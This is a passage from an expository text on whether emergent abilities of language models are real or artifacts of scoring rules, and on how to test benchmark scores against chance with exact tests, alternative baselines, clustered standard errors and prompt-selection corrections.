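| 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 | practically none |

Raising the share of correct tokens from 0.2 to 0.5 adds only 3 percentage points to accuracy, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 56.

The last column shows the effect of a small test. With 100 questions, the resolution is one percentage point, which is too coarse to measure an accuracy of 0.0003 or 0.002. At a probability of 0.2 per token, for example, a model gets only one whole answer in 3,125 right on average. Models at both accuracies will usually score zero, so a graph will show a flat line despite a sevenfold improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute apparent jumps to three factors: a scoring rule that distorts the error rate, too few questions to measure small models, and too few large models to fill in the curve.

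The formula in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" assumes that errors are independent, which the paper accepts is false. One mistaken carry, for instance, can spoil two digits. When errors cluster like this, more answers are entirely right than the formula predicts, but accuracy can still rise slowly at first and quickly later.

Multiple-choice questions need a different argument, because the answer may be a single letter. Testers usually take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. If the right option has a probability of 0.24 and the strongest rival has 0.28, the model scores nothing, and moving 0.05 from the rival to the right option earns full marks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, expresses the general case as

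$$A_s = \mathbb{P}\{Z_s > \tau\}$$

where $Z_s$ is an underlying score at scale $s$, $\tau$ is the threshold for a correct answer and $A_s$ is the reported accuracy.

The jump in accuracy looks sharper when the underlying scores on individual questions differ less. Suppose the average underlying score rises by 1 for each tenfold increase in scale, and the scores on individual questions are normally distributed around that average. If their standard deviation is 0.2, accuracy climbs from 2% to 98% as scale grows about sixfold. If it is 1, accuracy rises only from 34% to 66% over the same range. So scoring each question as all-or-nothing makes the average jump only if the questions cross the threshold at about the same scale.

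### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped at the largest scale. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, they saw steady improvement.

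They then generated more questions, which let the test measure lower accuracies. All four models now scored above chance on accuracy itself, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. The small models had scored zero earlier because the test had too few questions. Even the smallest model had some ability to do this arithmetic under Ruth's rule, which requires only a score that guessing cannot explain, but none under Omar's rule, which requires at least 50%.

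This is good evidence against the claim that the smaller models lacked the ability. It is weaker evidence that progress was smooth, because four models are too few to show much about the shape of a curve, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

For other model families, the researchers used published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if emergence were a property of the models, it should appear under all reasonable scoring rules for a given task. They found claimed cases under only 4 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred rules, using a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand. Two rules, exact match and the usual multiple-choice rule, accounted for over 92% of the cases.

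That percentage needs to be compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that came from those two rules. If they produced most of the results, most jumps would appear under them even if the rules didn't cause the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-Bench often applies several rules to the same task. They also took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice rule and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better. The jumps disappeared, although other researchers later disputed what that meant.

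Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in models that process images, where nobody had reported emergence:

- They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, an ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.
- They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose with size, but a jump appeared when the network had to classify several characters correctly to score at all.
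- They got a similar result with handwritten digits and an older type of network.

These experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to create the appearance of emergence, but not that it did so in any particular language model. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some earlier claims of emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming language models cannot have such abilities.

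### The emergence score

To search BIG-Bench for jumps automatically, Schaeffer and colleagues borrowed a formula from the benchmark's creators. With models in order of scale and $y_i$ as the test score of the $i$-th model, it is

$$\frac{\text{sign}(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i)\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\text{median}\{(y_i - y_{i-1})^2\}}}$$

The numerator is the gap between the best and worst test scores, with a minus sign if the best score came from a smaller model than the worst. The denominator is the size of the typical change in score from one model to the next. A large emergence score means that the total change was much bigger than the typical change between models.

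Five models that score 25%, 34%, 43%, 52% and 61% have an emergence score of 4, because the total rise of 36 points is four times the usual step. If they instead score 25%, 26%, 25%, 26% and 60%, the emergence score is 35. The three checkpoints that Ruth and Omar disagree about have an emergence score of about 2.

The formula treats every test score as exact. On 100 four-option questions, a guesser's score has a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points, so four guessing models could easily get 22%, 28%, 23% and 27%. If the fifth model scored 60%, the emergence score would be about 7 instead of 35, although the models' true abilities had not changed. Sampling error can also raise the emergence score. Five models that are all guessing might score 25%, 25%, 26%, 25% and 33%, which gives an emergence score of 8, twice that of the steady climb.

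Schaeffer and colleagues say that a high value only suggests emergence, so they also used the hand-annotated list. They warn that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, scoring rule and model family that chance alone could produce some convincing graphs of a sudden jump. It has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules per task and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations, although the paper gives the total as about a million.

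The hand annotation for the 2022 paper was subjective. Two researchers classified 210 tasks together and labelled a task "emergent" only when both were confident. They judged by eye because any numerical definition of "near-random" would also have involved a subjective choice.

### When only a perfect answer is useful

One objection to the argument from scoring rules is that people often need the whole answer to be right. Someone adding up an invoice gains little from a total with four correct digits out of five. Edit distance also doesn't measure how much a mistake matters. If the right answer is 4,832, both 4,833 and 9,832 are one edit away.

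Wei and colleagues make a similar point about two BIG-Bench tasks, unscrambling words and copying text according to instructions. They consider exact match the only sensible rule for both, because the tasks test whether the model can manipulate words precisely. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best rule may depend on what people want, and say they know of no study on whether human judgements of quality have thresholds of this kind.

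This reply supports calling a jump real in the sense that matters to a user, because a model that goes from 3% to 59% on five-digit sums has become much more useful, however smoothly its token probabilities rose. But it does little to show that the jump was unpredictable. A forecaster who had tracked the probability of each token could have estimated when the model would start getting whole answers right.

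Some scoring rules that give partial credit can also make gradual improvement look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, which compare a written answer with reference texts by their shared word sequences. Both scores fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly, for example from 0.05 to 0.1. This weakens the evidence from the three written tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under every available rule, since BLEU and ROUGE were among those rules.

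### Jumps under continuous scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that some jumps remain when they score the model's probabilities directly, which is evidence that scoring rules don't cause all the jumps. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on English and Chinese text, tested checkpoints on 12 datasets, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size.

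A small model trained for longer did about as well as a larger one with the same loss. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, followed the same pattern. On eight datasets, scores improved from the beginning of training. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

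For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous scores, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. Performance relative to guessing still turned upwards at about the same loss. They therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The score on such an ability has much the same shape as the bent line that Snell and colleagues fitted, staying at the level of guessing until the loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls to a threshold $\eta$. This can account for thresholds in model size as well. With a fixed amount of training data, the loss depends on size roughly as $\mathcal{L}(N) = \mathcal{L}_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha_N}$, so the ability appears once

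$$N \geq N_0\,(\eta - \mathcal{L}_\infty)^{-1/\alpha_N}$$

The Brier score kept improving even before the threshold, but it can improve without a model getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model knows nothing about the questions and always gives option A a probability of 1. On four-option questions with evenly distributed answers, it scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, which averages 1.5. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$. Lower scores are better, so the second model does much better than the first, even though it also cannot tell which answer is right. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress.

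They applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA results in which emergence had disappeared under the Brier score. They assumed that those scores had been divided by the number of options, which gives guessing baselines of 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16 for the four tasks. Only the largest model beat these baselines. On this reading, the smooth curves mostly show models learning to guess with less confidence, and the ability to choose correctly still appeared only at the largest scale. This conclusion depends on the assumption about scaling.

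This evidence supports the view that some jumps are real, because the flat part of the curve remains under continuous scoring. It gives less support to the claim that the jumps are sharp, because scores climbed gradually after the threshold. A forecaster could not predict the threshold from the flat part of the curve, but it came at about the same loss for all four datasets, so having seen it on one would help predict it on the others.

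The format of the test might still partly explain the MMLU result. A continuous score for choosing among labelled options measures only that skill, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on similar tasks made improvement on MMLU begin in far smaller models. But format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start in the same models. Du and colleagues suggest that the results differ because MMLU is harder, since it requires outside knowledge while RACE supplies an article containing the answer.

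Loss is also an imperfect measure of progress because it depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens. A threshold of 2.2 therefore doesn't carry over to a model trained on different data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of research with small models, cites later work that supports the concern about training data but not the one about tokens. In that work, pretraining loss tracked capability across changes in scale, architecture and even tokenization, as long as the training data stayed the same.

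### Probability on the wrong options

Some of the researchers who had proposed continuous scoring later found that it does not make multiple-choice results predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined how models from five families scored on individual questions from 12 benchmarks. They calculated how closely each question's score correlated with training computation at several steps in converting the raw probability to the final mark.

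A model assigns the right answer a probability among everything it could write next. On ARC Challenge, a science test, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of questions. Counting only the options on offer, and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, reduced that share to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, and marking answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship again.

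Multiple-choice marks are hard to forecast because they depend on how the model spreads probability across the wrong options. If a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4, it answers correctly when the remaining 0.6 is divided equally, but incorrectly when all 0.6 is on one wrong option. A researcher therefore has to predict the probability of the most likely wrong option as well as that of the right one. For a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions does not cancel these variations, because moving probability between two wrong options changes the mark in some cases and not in others.

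Wei and colleagues had seen signs of this on three classification tasks. The log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers changed together as models grew and diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose. A smooth curve for the right answer alone can therefore fail to show the scale at which models start to give it a higher probability than the wrong answers.

These findings explain why a multiple-choice score can be unpredictable even if models improve smoothly at predicting text. They do not show that the score's eventual rise is sharp, or that it marks a change in how the model works.

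### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat average can also conceal changes in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and five BIG-Bench tasks whose scores had jumped. Their continuous score for each question is

$$-(\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the probability of the right option after rescaling the available options to add up to 1. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, it ignores how the model divides the rest among the wrong options. They averaged each question's score over all models below the jump, and used the result to sort the questions into groups by difficulty.

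As models grew, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then improved. Performance on the easiest questions improved, got worse and then improved again. In models too small to show the jump, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. The overall score began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easiest questions began to improve for the second time.

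One of the hardest MMLU questions asks which way heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an average probability of 0.29 to the option that would be right without the "doesn't", and 0.18 to the correct one. A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation can do worse on this question than one that has learned nothing. Wu and Lo think such distractions explain the early decline on hard questions.

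Sorting the questions into easy and hard groups may have contributed to the pattern. If small models favour option A, questions whose answer is A will look easy and the others will look hard. As larger models stop favouring A, scores will fall on the "easy" group and rise on the "hard" group, even if the questions are equally difficult.

Wu and Lo's results suggest that the scoring rule explains sudden emergence on some tasks but not others. They examined three tasks most closely. Continuous scoring removed the jump on one, a set of questions in Persian, but scores on the other two, MMLU and arithmetic, still rose sharply.

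Wu and Lo also used the pattern to forecast jumps in accuracy. Using only models below the jump, they fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, then averaged the two curves and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy missed it. If the method holds up, it makes such jumps easier to predict. But Wu and Lo located each jump by eye on the full graph before deciding which models to leave out, and they chose the shapes of their curves to suit the pattern they had seen. Someone forecasting an unknown jump could do neither. They also caution that some emergent abilities may not show this pattern.

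### Jumps within one training run

Comparisons between finished models leave large gaps in scale. Checkpoints from one training run are much closer together, and they still show some very abrupt changes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* gave Pythia models a sequence of numbers that began to repeat and tracked the probability of the correct next number. That probability stayed very small for much of the run, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the rise varied from run to run.

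Probability is a continuous score, so a pass mark did not create this jump. But probability can still exaggerate a jump. If the natural logarithm of the probability rises steadily from −8 to −4 to 0, the probability itself goes from 0.0003 to 0.02 to 1, and the first half of the improvement is barely visible on a graph with a linear scale.

The same researchers have stronger evidence that something inside the model had changed. A transformer's attention heads select which earlier parts of the text it draws on. The researchers took the attention patterns of a few heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. They also trained small transformers on an artificial task that required combining particular bits of a sequence. The loss itself had long plateaus and sudden drops on this task, and one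 drop that they examined in detail coincided with two heads learning which bits to use for one part of the output.

These results support the claim that some jumps are sharp and real, at least for narrow skills. The main Pythia experiments used one prompt per task, and the score on a benchmark with thousands of varied questions may rise smoothly even if the model abruptly learns to answer each one. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a related hypothesis, from Michaud and colleagues, that models learn many separate small skills. If so, a task that needs several of these skills would become possible only once the model had learned the last one.

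*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that scoring rules explain some but not all reported cases of emergence. It cites sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. According to the review, it is still unclear which changes in behaviour correspond to changes in mechanism.

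### Predicting scores from small models

Forecasting is the most direct test of whether jumps are unpredictable, and results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on predicting test scores from pretraining loss. They found that scores closely fit a straight-line trend, after suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Smooth loss therefore does not guarantee a predictable score, although a poor fit does not show that an ability is emergent, because a score may also be noisy or get worse with scale. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also describes test scores as difficult to forecast, even with carefully chosen scoring rules.

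Small models that score near zero are a particular problem, because they give a forecaster no trend to extend. Researchers have tried leaving these models out, switching to a continuous score, and sampling so many answers that even a very weak model succeeds occasionally. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, instead made the test easier. They gave models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. They then varied the amount of help and fitted one formula to all the results:

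$$\text{accuracy} = \max\big(F,\; B + (A - B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the logarithm of training computation, $H$ is the amount of help and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve. $F$ is the floor at which weak models remain, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. In the formula, adding help has much the same effect as adding computation. Setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

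Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with Delphi, a family of models trained for the study of scaling. Without hints, every model trained with less than 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%. Using hints from a stronger model and only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the accuracy of a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation to within 3 percentage points of its actual 25.9%. An ordinary forecast from the same models' scores without hints was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP improved it by only one point. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

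The study also supports the earlier argument about resolution. Seven weak models had true accuracies between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and ranking them took 4,096 attempts at each problem. With one attempt per problem, most would probably have scored zero.

The method needs a worked solution to every problem, and sometimes a suitable stronger model. The Delphi forecasts also relied on averaging several training runs at most scales. With one run at each scale, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The researchers already had the large models' results when they tested the method, so they have yet to show that it works for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

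Even so, the Delphi result shows that the rise in GSM8K scores was predictable, although it fits Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence. The small models' scores on the original test did not reveal the coming rise, but the same models provided enough information for a good forecast.

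## Testing whether a mean score is better than guessing

Ruth concludes that a checkpoint has an ability when guessing cannot plausibly explain its score. To apply this rule to the scores of 26%, 31% and 38%, she has to calculate how often guessing would produce a score at least as high as each one.

### The exact test

Her null hypothesis is that the checkpoint has a probability of $p = 0.25$ of getting each question right, independently of the others. The probability of at least $k$ right answers out of $n$ is then

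$$P(X \geq k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

The sum is the one-sided p-value, and each term is the probability of exactly $j$ right answers. The factor $p^j(1-p)^{n-j}$ is the probability of answering one particular set of $j$ questions correctly and the rest incorrectly, and $\binom{n}{j}$ is the number of such sets.

| Checkpoint | Right answers | Exact one-sided p | Normal approximation | Exact p, doubled |
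|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 26 | 0.447 | 0.409 | 0.893 |
| Middle | 31 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| Late | 38 | 0.0027 | 0.0013 | 0.0055 |

A guesser would get 26 or more questions right nearly half the time, 31 or more about one time in ten, and 38 or more about once in 364 tests. Only the late checkpoint's score is significant at the conventional level of 0.05. The lowest significant score is 33, with a p-value of 0.045. The middle checkpoint may still have some skill, because a test of 100 questions often fails to detect a small advantage over guessing.

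The normal approximation replaces the sum with a bell curve. It measures how many standard errors the score $\bar{s}$ lies above the chance level $p$:

$$z = \frac{\bar{s} - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}$$

For 100 four-option questions, the standard error under guessing is 4.33 percentage points, so the late checkpoint's $z$ is 13/4.33, or 3.0. The approximation makes all three results look a little stronger than they are, mainly because it treats the number of right answers as continuous. Subtracting half a question from each count largely fixes this for the first two, giving 0.454 and 0.102, and raises the third to 0.0019. A computer can calculate the exact sum instantly, so right-or-wrong tests of this size don't need the approximation. It is more useful for scores with partial credit, which don't follow a binomial distribution.

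### Scores below chance

A one-sided test counts only high scores as evidence against guessing. A two-sided test also counts surprisingly low ones, and its simplest version doubles the p-value of the smaller tail. On Ruth's test, doubling raises the lowest passing score from 33 to 35. The one-sided test suits Ruth because she wants to know whether a checkpoint does better than guessing, provided she chose it before seeing the scores. Switching to it after a two-sided result of 0.08 would halve the p-value to 0.04 without any new evidence.

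But the one-sided test can miss real learning. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia checkpoints sentences such as "After Anna and Paul arrived, Paul gave the keys to", which should continue with "Anna". They counted how often the model preferred the right name to the repeated one. The 160-million-parameter model began near 50%, fell to 31.7% at training step 2,000, and later got nearly every sentence right. Accuracy also dipped below 50% in each of nine more runs with different seeds, data orders or starting weights, and the low points averaged 27.7%.

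This happened because a group of attention heads copied the repeated name before other parts of the network had learned to suppress it. If the checkpoint scored 32 on a test of 100 such sentences, the one-sided p-value would be 0.9999 and the two-sided p-value would be 0.0004. Ruth's rule would treat this checkpoint like a guesser, although it had learned a definite but wrong habit. Accuracy also had to pass through 50% as it recovered, and at that point even a two-sided test would not distinguish the model from a guesser.

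### What kind of guesser

The 25% figure assumes a guesser who picks each of the four options equally often. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, show that this guesser's expected score is still 25% even if some options are correct more often than others, because each guess has a one-in-four chance of being right.

When a question can have several right answers, the average score from random guessing depends on how the guesser decides how many options to select. In the malware part of *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a cybersecurity benchmark, each question has nine options and the model must select exactly the right ones. A guesser who picks a random number of options, then selects that many at random, would average 0.63%. One who always selects a single option would average 4.3%, because about 39% of the questions have just one right option. A model that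 scored 2% would therefore be well above chance by the first method but well below it by the second.

Another possible null hypothesis is that the model does no better than a guesser who always gives the most common answer. Suppose A is the right answer to 32 of Ruth's 100 questions. A guesser who always chose A would score 32%. If Ruth tests the late checkpoint against 32% instead of 25%, the p-value rises from 0.0027 to 0.12.

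This choice reverses a published result. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested models that accept sound as well as text. One part of the test had 975 questions that asked the models to name the emotion in wordless sounds such as laughs and sighs. Random guessing would score 12.5%, and always naming the most common emotion would score 32.6%. Five models scored between 15.7% and 22.7%. Even the lowest score has a p-value of about 0.002 against random guessing, so under Ruth's rule all five models can recognise something in the sounds. But all five scored lower than they would have by ignoring the sounds and always naming the most common emotion.

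The commonest answer is a demanding standard here, because a model that sees only the questions has no way of knowing which answer is commonest. Chen and colleagues also calculate what each model would have scored if it had kept its own answering habits but ignored the input:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}] = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of questions whose correct answer is $i$. Two models scored 22.7% on the wordless sounds, compared with a baseline of about 11.5%. This is fair evidence that their answers depended on the sounds, although models with this accuracy would be of little use in an application that needed to recognise emotions.

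This baseline is uninformative when every question has the same right answer. In another part of the test, all the written sentences were emotionally neutral, so "neutral" was always correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro and its baseline both scored 96.6%. A model that understood every sentence and a model that always answered "neutral" would give the same answers, so no calculation on those answers could tell them apart.

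### Answering without the question

A model can also beat random guessing by spotting patterns in the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They then tested it on questions that they had kept out of its training:

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only |
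|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the added wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues think that options written by language models make such patterns more common. If Ruth's test resembled MMLU, the late checkpoint's 38% would be one percentage point below the score of a model that answered without seeing the questions.

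This null may be too strict, because fine-tuning taught the model which patterns to look for. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that sees the question may also not need the shortcut. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) challenges the usual assumption that models succeed without the question only by using shallow cues. Across 36 combinations of model and benchmark, reasoning before answering raised accuracy in 27 when the model saw the question, but in only 15 when it saw just the options.

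*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) uses a simpler baseline that needs no fine-tuning. It removes the question and picks the answer option to which the tested model assigns the highest probability. If the late checkpoint scored 36% without the question, most of its apparent advantage over guessing would come from the options.

Even an untrained network can score above the nominal chance level. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched language models for features, which are internal values that respond to one kind of word, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance. Networks with random weights scored 0.60 to 0.68, because random processing preserves some of the similarity between input words. The trained networks scored 0.76 to 0.84. A trained network that scored 0.65 would be above chance but still within the range of the untrained networks.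 For a fine-tuned model, the natural baseline is the same model before fine-tuning. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) includes this comparison because a model may already prefer the right option, for example when the right city is much larger than the others.

Which null Ruth should use therefore depends on what she wants to claim. If she claims only that a checkpoint's answers are not random, a null of 25% is enough. To claim that the checkpoint uses the questions, she also needs its score with the questions removed.

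### Two sources of luck

A p-value measures how badly guessing fits the score, but it does not estimate the checkpoint's true score. For that Ruth needs a standard error, and Miller derives one by splitting the score on each question into two parts:

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

The first part, $x_i$, is the average score that the model would get on question $i$ over many attempts. The second, $\epsilon_i$, is the luck of one attempt, and its variance is $\sigma_i^2$. If the questions are independent draws from a larger population, the variance of the mean score is

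$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

The standard error is the square root of this. In practice a tester can estimate it from the scores themselves, including scores with partial credit:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

For right-or-wrong scores, this is almost the same as the formula $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$, which gives the late checkpoint a standard error of 4.9 points.

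Adding questions reduces both kinds of luck. Asking each question $K$ times and averaging the scores reduces only the second, because $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ becomes $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K$ while $\text{Var}(x)$ stays the same. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so $\text{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ is 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

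If the answer is a single token, testers can reach that limit directly by scoring the probability that the model gives to the right token. Miller advises against seeking the same benefit by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. If the probability of a right answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions on a true-or-false test, the expected score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its preferred answer and scores 75%, so lowering the temperature changes the quantity being measured.

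### Why repeated answers are not new questions

Suppose the middle checkpoint answers each of the 100 questions ten times, giving the same answer to a question every time, and gets 310 of the 1,000 answers right. Ruth learns nothing from the repeats about how it would do on other questions. But if she treats them as 1,000 independent answers, the p-value against 25% falls from 0.10 to about 0.00001, which would seem to be very strong evidence that the checkpoint has the ability.

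A model that lacks the relevant knowledge may have arbitrary preferences that it repeats on every attempt. A test that pools all 1,000 answers cannot rule this out, because it assumes that a guessing model picks afresh each time. The safe procedure is to average the ten scores for each question first, and then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

Pooling also understates the error when the answers do vary. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly across questions, ten answers to each of 100 questions give a true standard error of 3.2 points, but the pooled calculation gives 1.6.

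Similarly, adding variants of the same question can do little to reduce a score's standard error. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a mathematics benchmark made from 100 templates, each with 20 versions. A model's score in one language still has a standard error of 2.29 points. Increasing the versions per template from 10 to 20 reduced the standard error by only 3%, and an unlimited number would reduce it by at most another 3.4%. Halving the standard error would take about 400 templates.

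### Questions that come in groups

Many reading tests ask several questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all of its questions wrong, so those questions provide less information than the same number about separate passages. Miller allows for this by adding up, within each group of related questions, or cluster, how far the scores lie above or below the mean, and only then squaring the totals:

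$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$. If scores within a cluster tend to be high or low together, their differences from the mean add up and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the differences partly cancel out and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

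Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What forms a cluster | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions on one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | One problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | Questions on one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |

DROP's clustered standard error is about three times its ordinary one. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The adjustment for RACE-H is small, partly because RACE-H has only about three questions per passage, while DROP has about 16.

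Suppose Ruth's 100 questions come from 20 passages and, in the worst case, the late checkpoint gets either every question on a passage right or every one wrong. The test then gives only 20 independent results. The standard error rises from 4.9 to about 11 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 59%, which includes the chance level.

### Variation between prompts

The wording and layout of a prompt, and the solved examples in it, can also change a score. The effect of a prompt applies to the whole test, so adding questions does not average it out. Suppose that rewording the instructions typically moves the late checkpoint's true score by 3 points. If the prompt varies independently of the questions, the combined standard error is

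$$\sqrt{4.9^2 + 3^2} \approx 5.7$$

With 10,000 questions, the first number would fall to about 0.5, but the total would still be 3.0. The only way to reduce the rest is to test several prompts and average the results.

That treats the prompt as a source of error, which makes sense if the claim is about how the model does under ordinary wordings. Someone who wants to know what the model can do under good conditions, as in the conditional analysis, will look for the best prompt instead. The search makes lucky scores more likely, and Yauney and Mimno propose a null that allows for it. If a researcher tries $t$ prompts and reports the best score, they compare it with the best of $t$ independent guessers. The probability that at least one of those guessers gets $k$ or more right is

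$$p_{\max} = 1 - \big(1 - P(X \geq k)\big)^t$$

A score of 38% would have a p-value of 0.027 if it were the best result from 10 prompts and 0.42 if it were the best from 200.

Yauney and Mimno tried this on six compressed models with about 7 billion parameters each, using 16 BIG-Bench tasks and mostly 200 different selections of solved examples per task. Out of 288 best scores, 255 were above the usual chance level, but 56 of those (22%) were no higher than the best guesser could expect to get. On one task, which asked for the film described by a row of emoji, 11 of the 18 best scores were among these 56.

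The problem is much smaller for stronger models or fewer prompts. In a reanalysis of other researchers' results on harder BIG-Bench tasks, with 10 prompts each, only 3.3% of the above-chance results changed. The null hypothesis assumes that the guessers are independent, but one model's answers to similar prompts tend to agree, so the correction may be too severe. A researcher with enough questions can avoid the correction by choosing the prompt on one set and testing it once on another.

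### Better intervals for small tests

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept this interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but argue that it is unreliable for those with fewer than a few hundred.

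A simulation study, in which the true accuracy was known, checked how often the usual 95% confidence intervals contain it. The study drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each one, it generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 simulated tests. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed scores, also contained the true accuracy too rarely.

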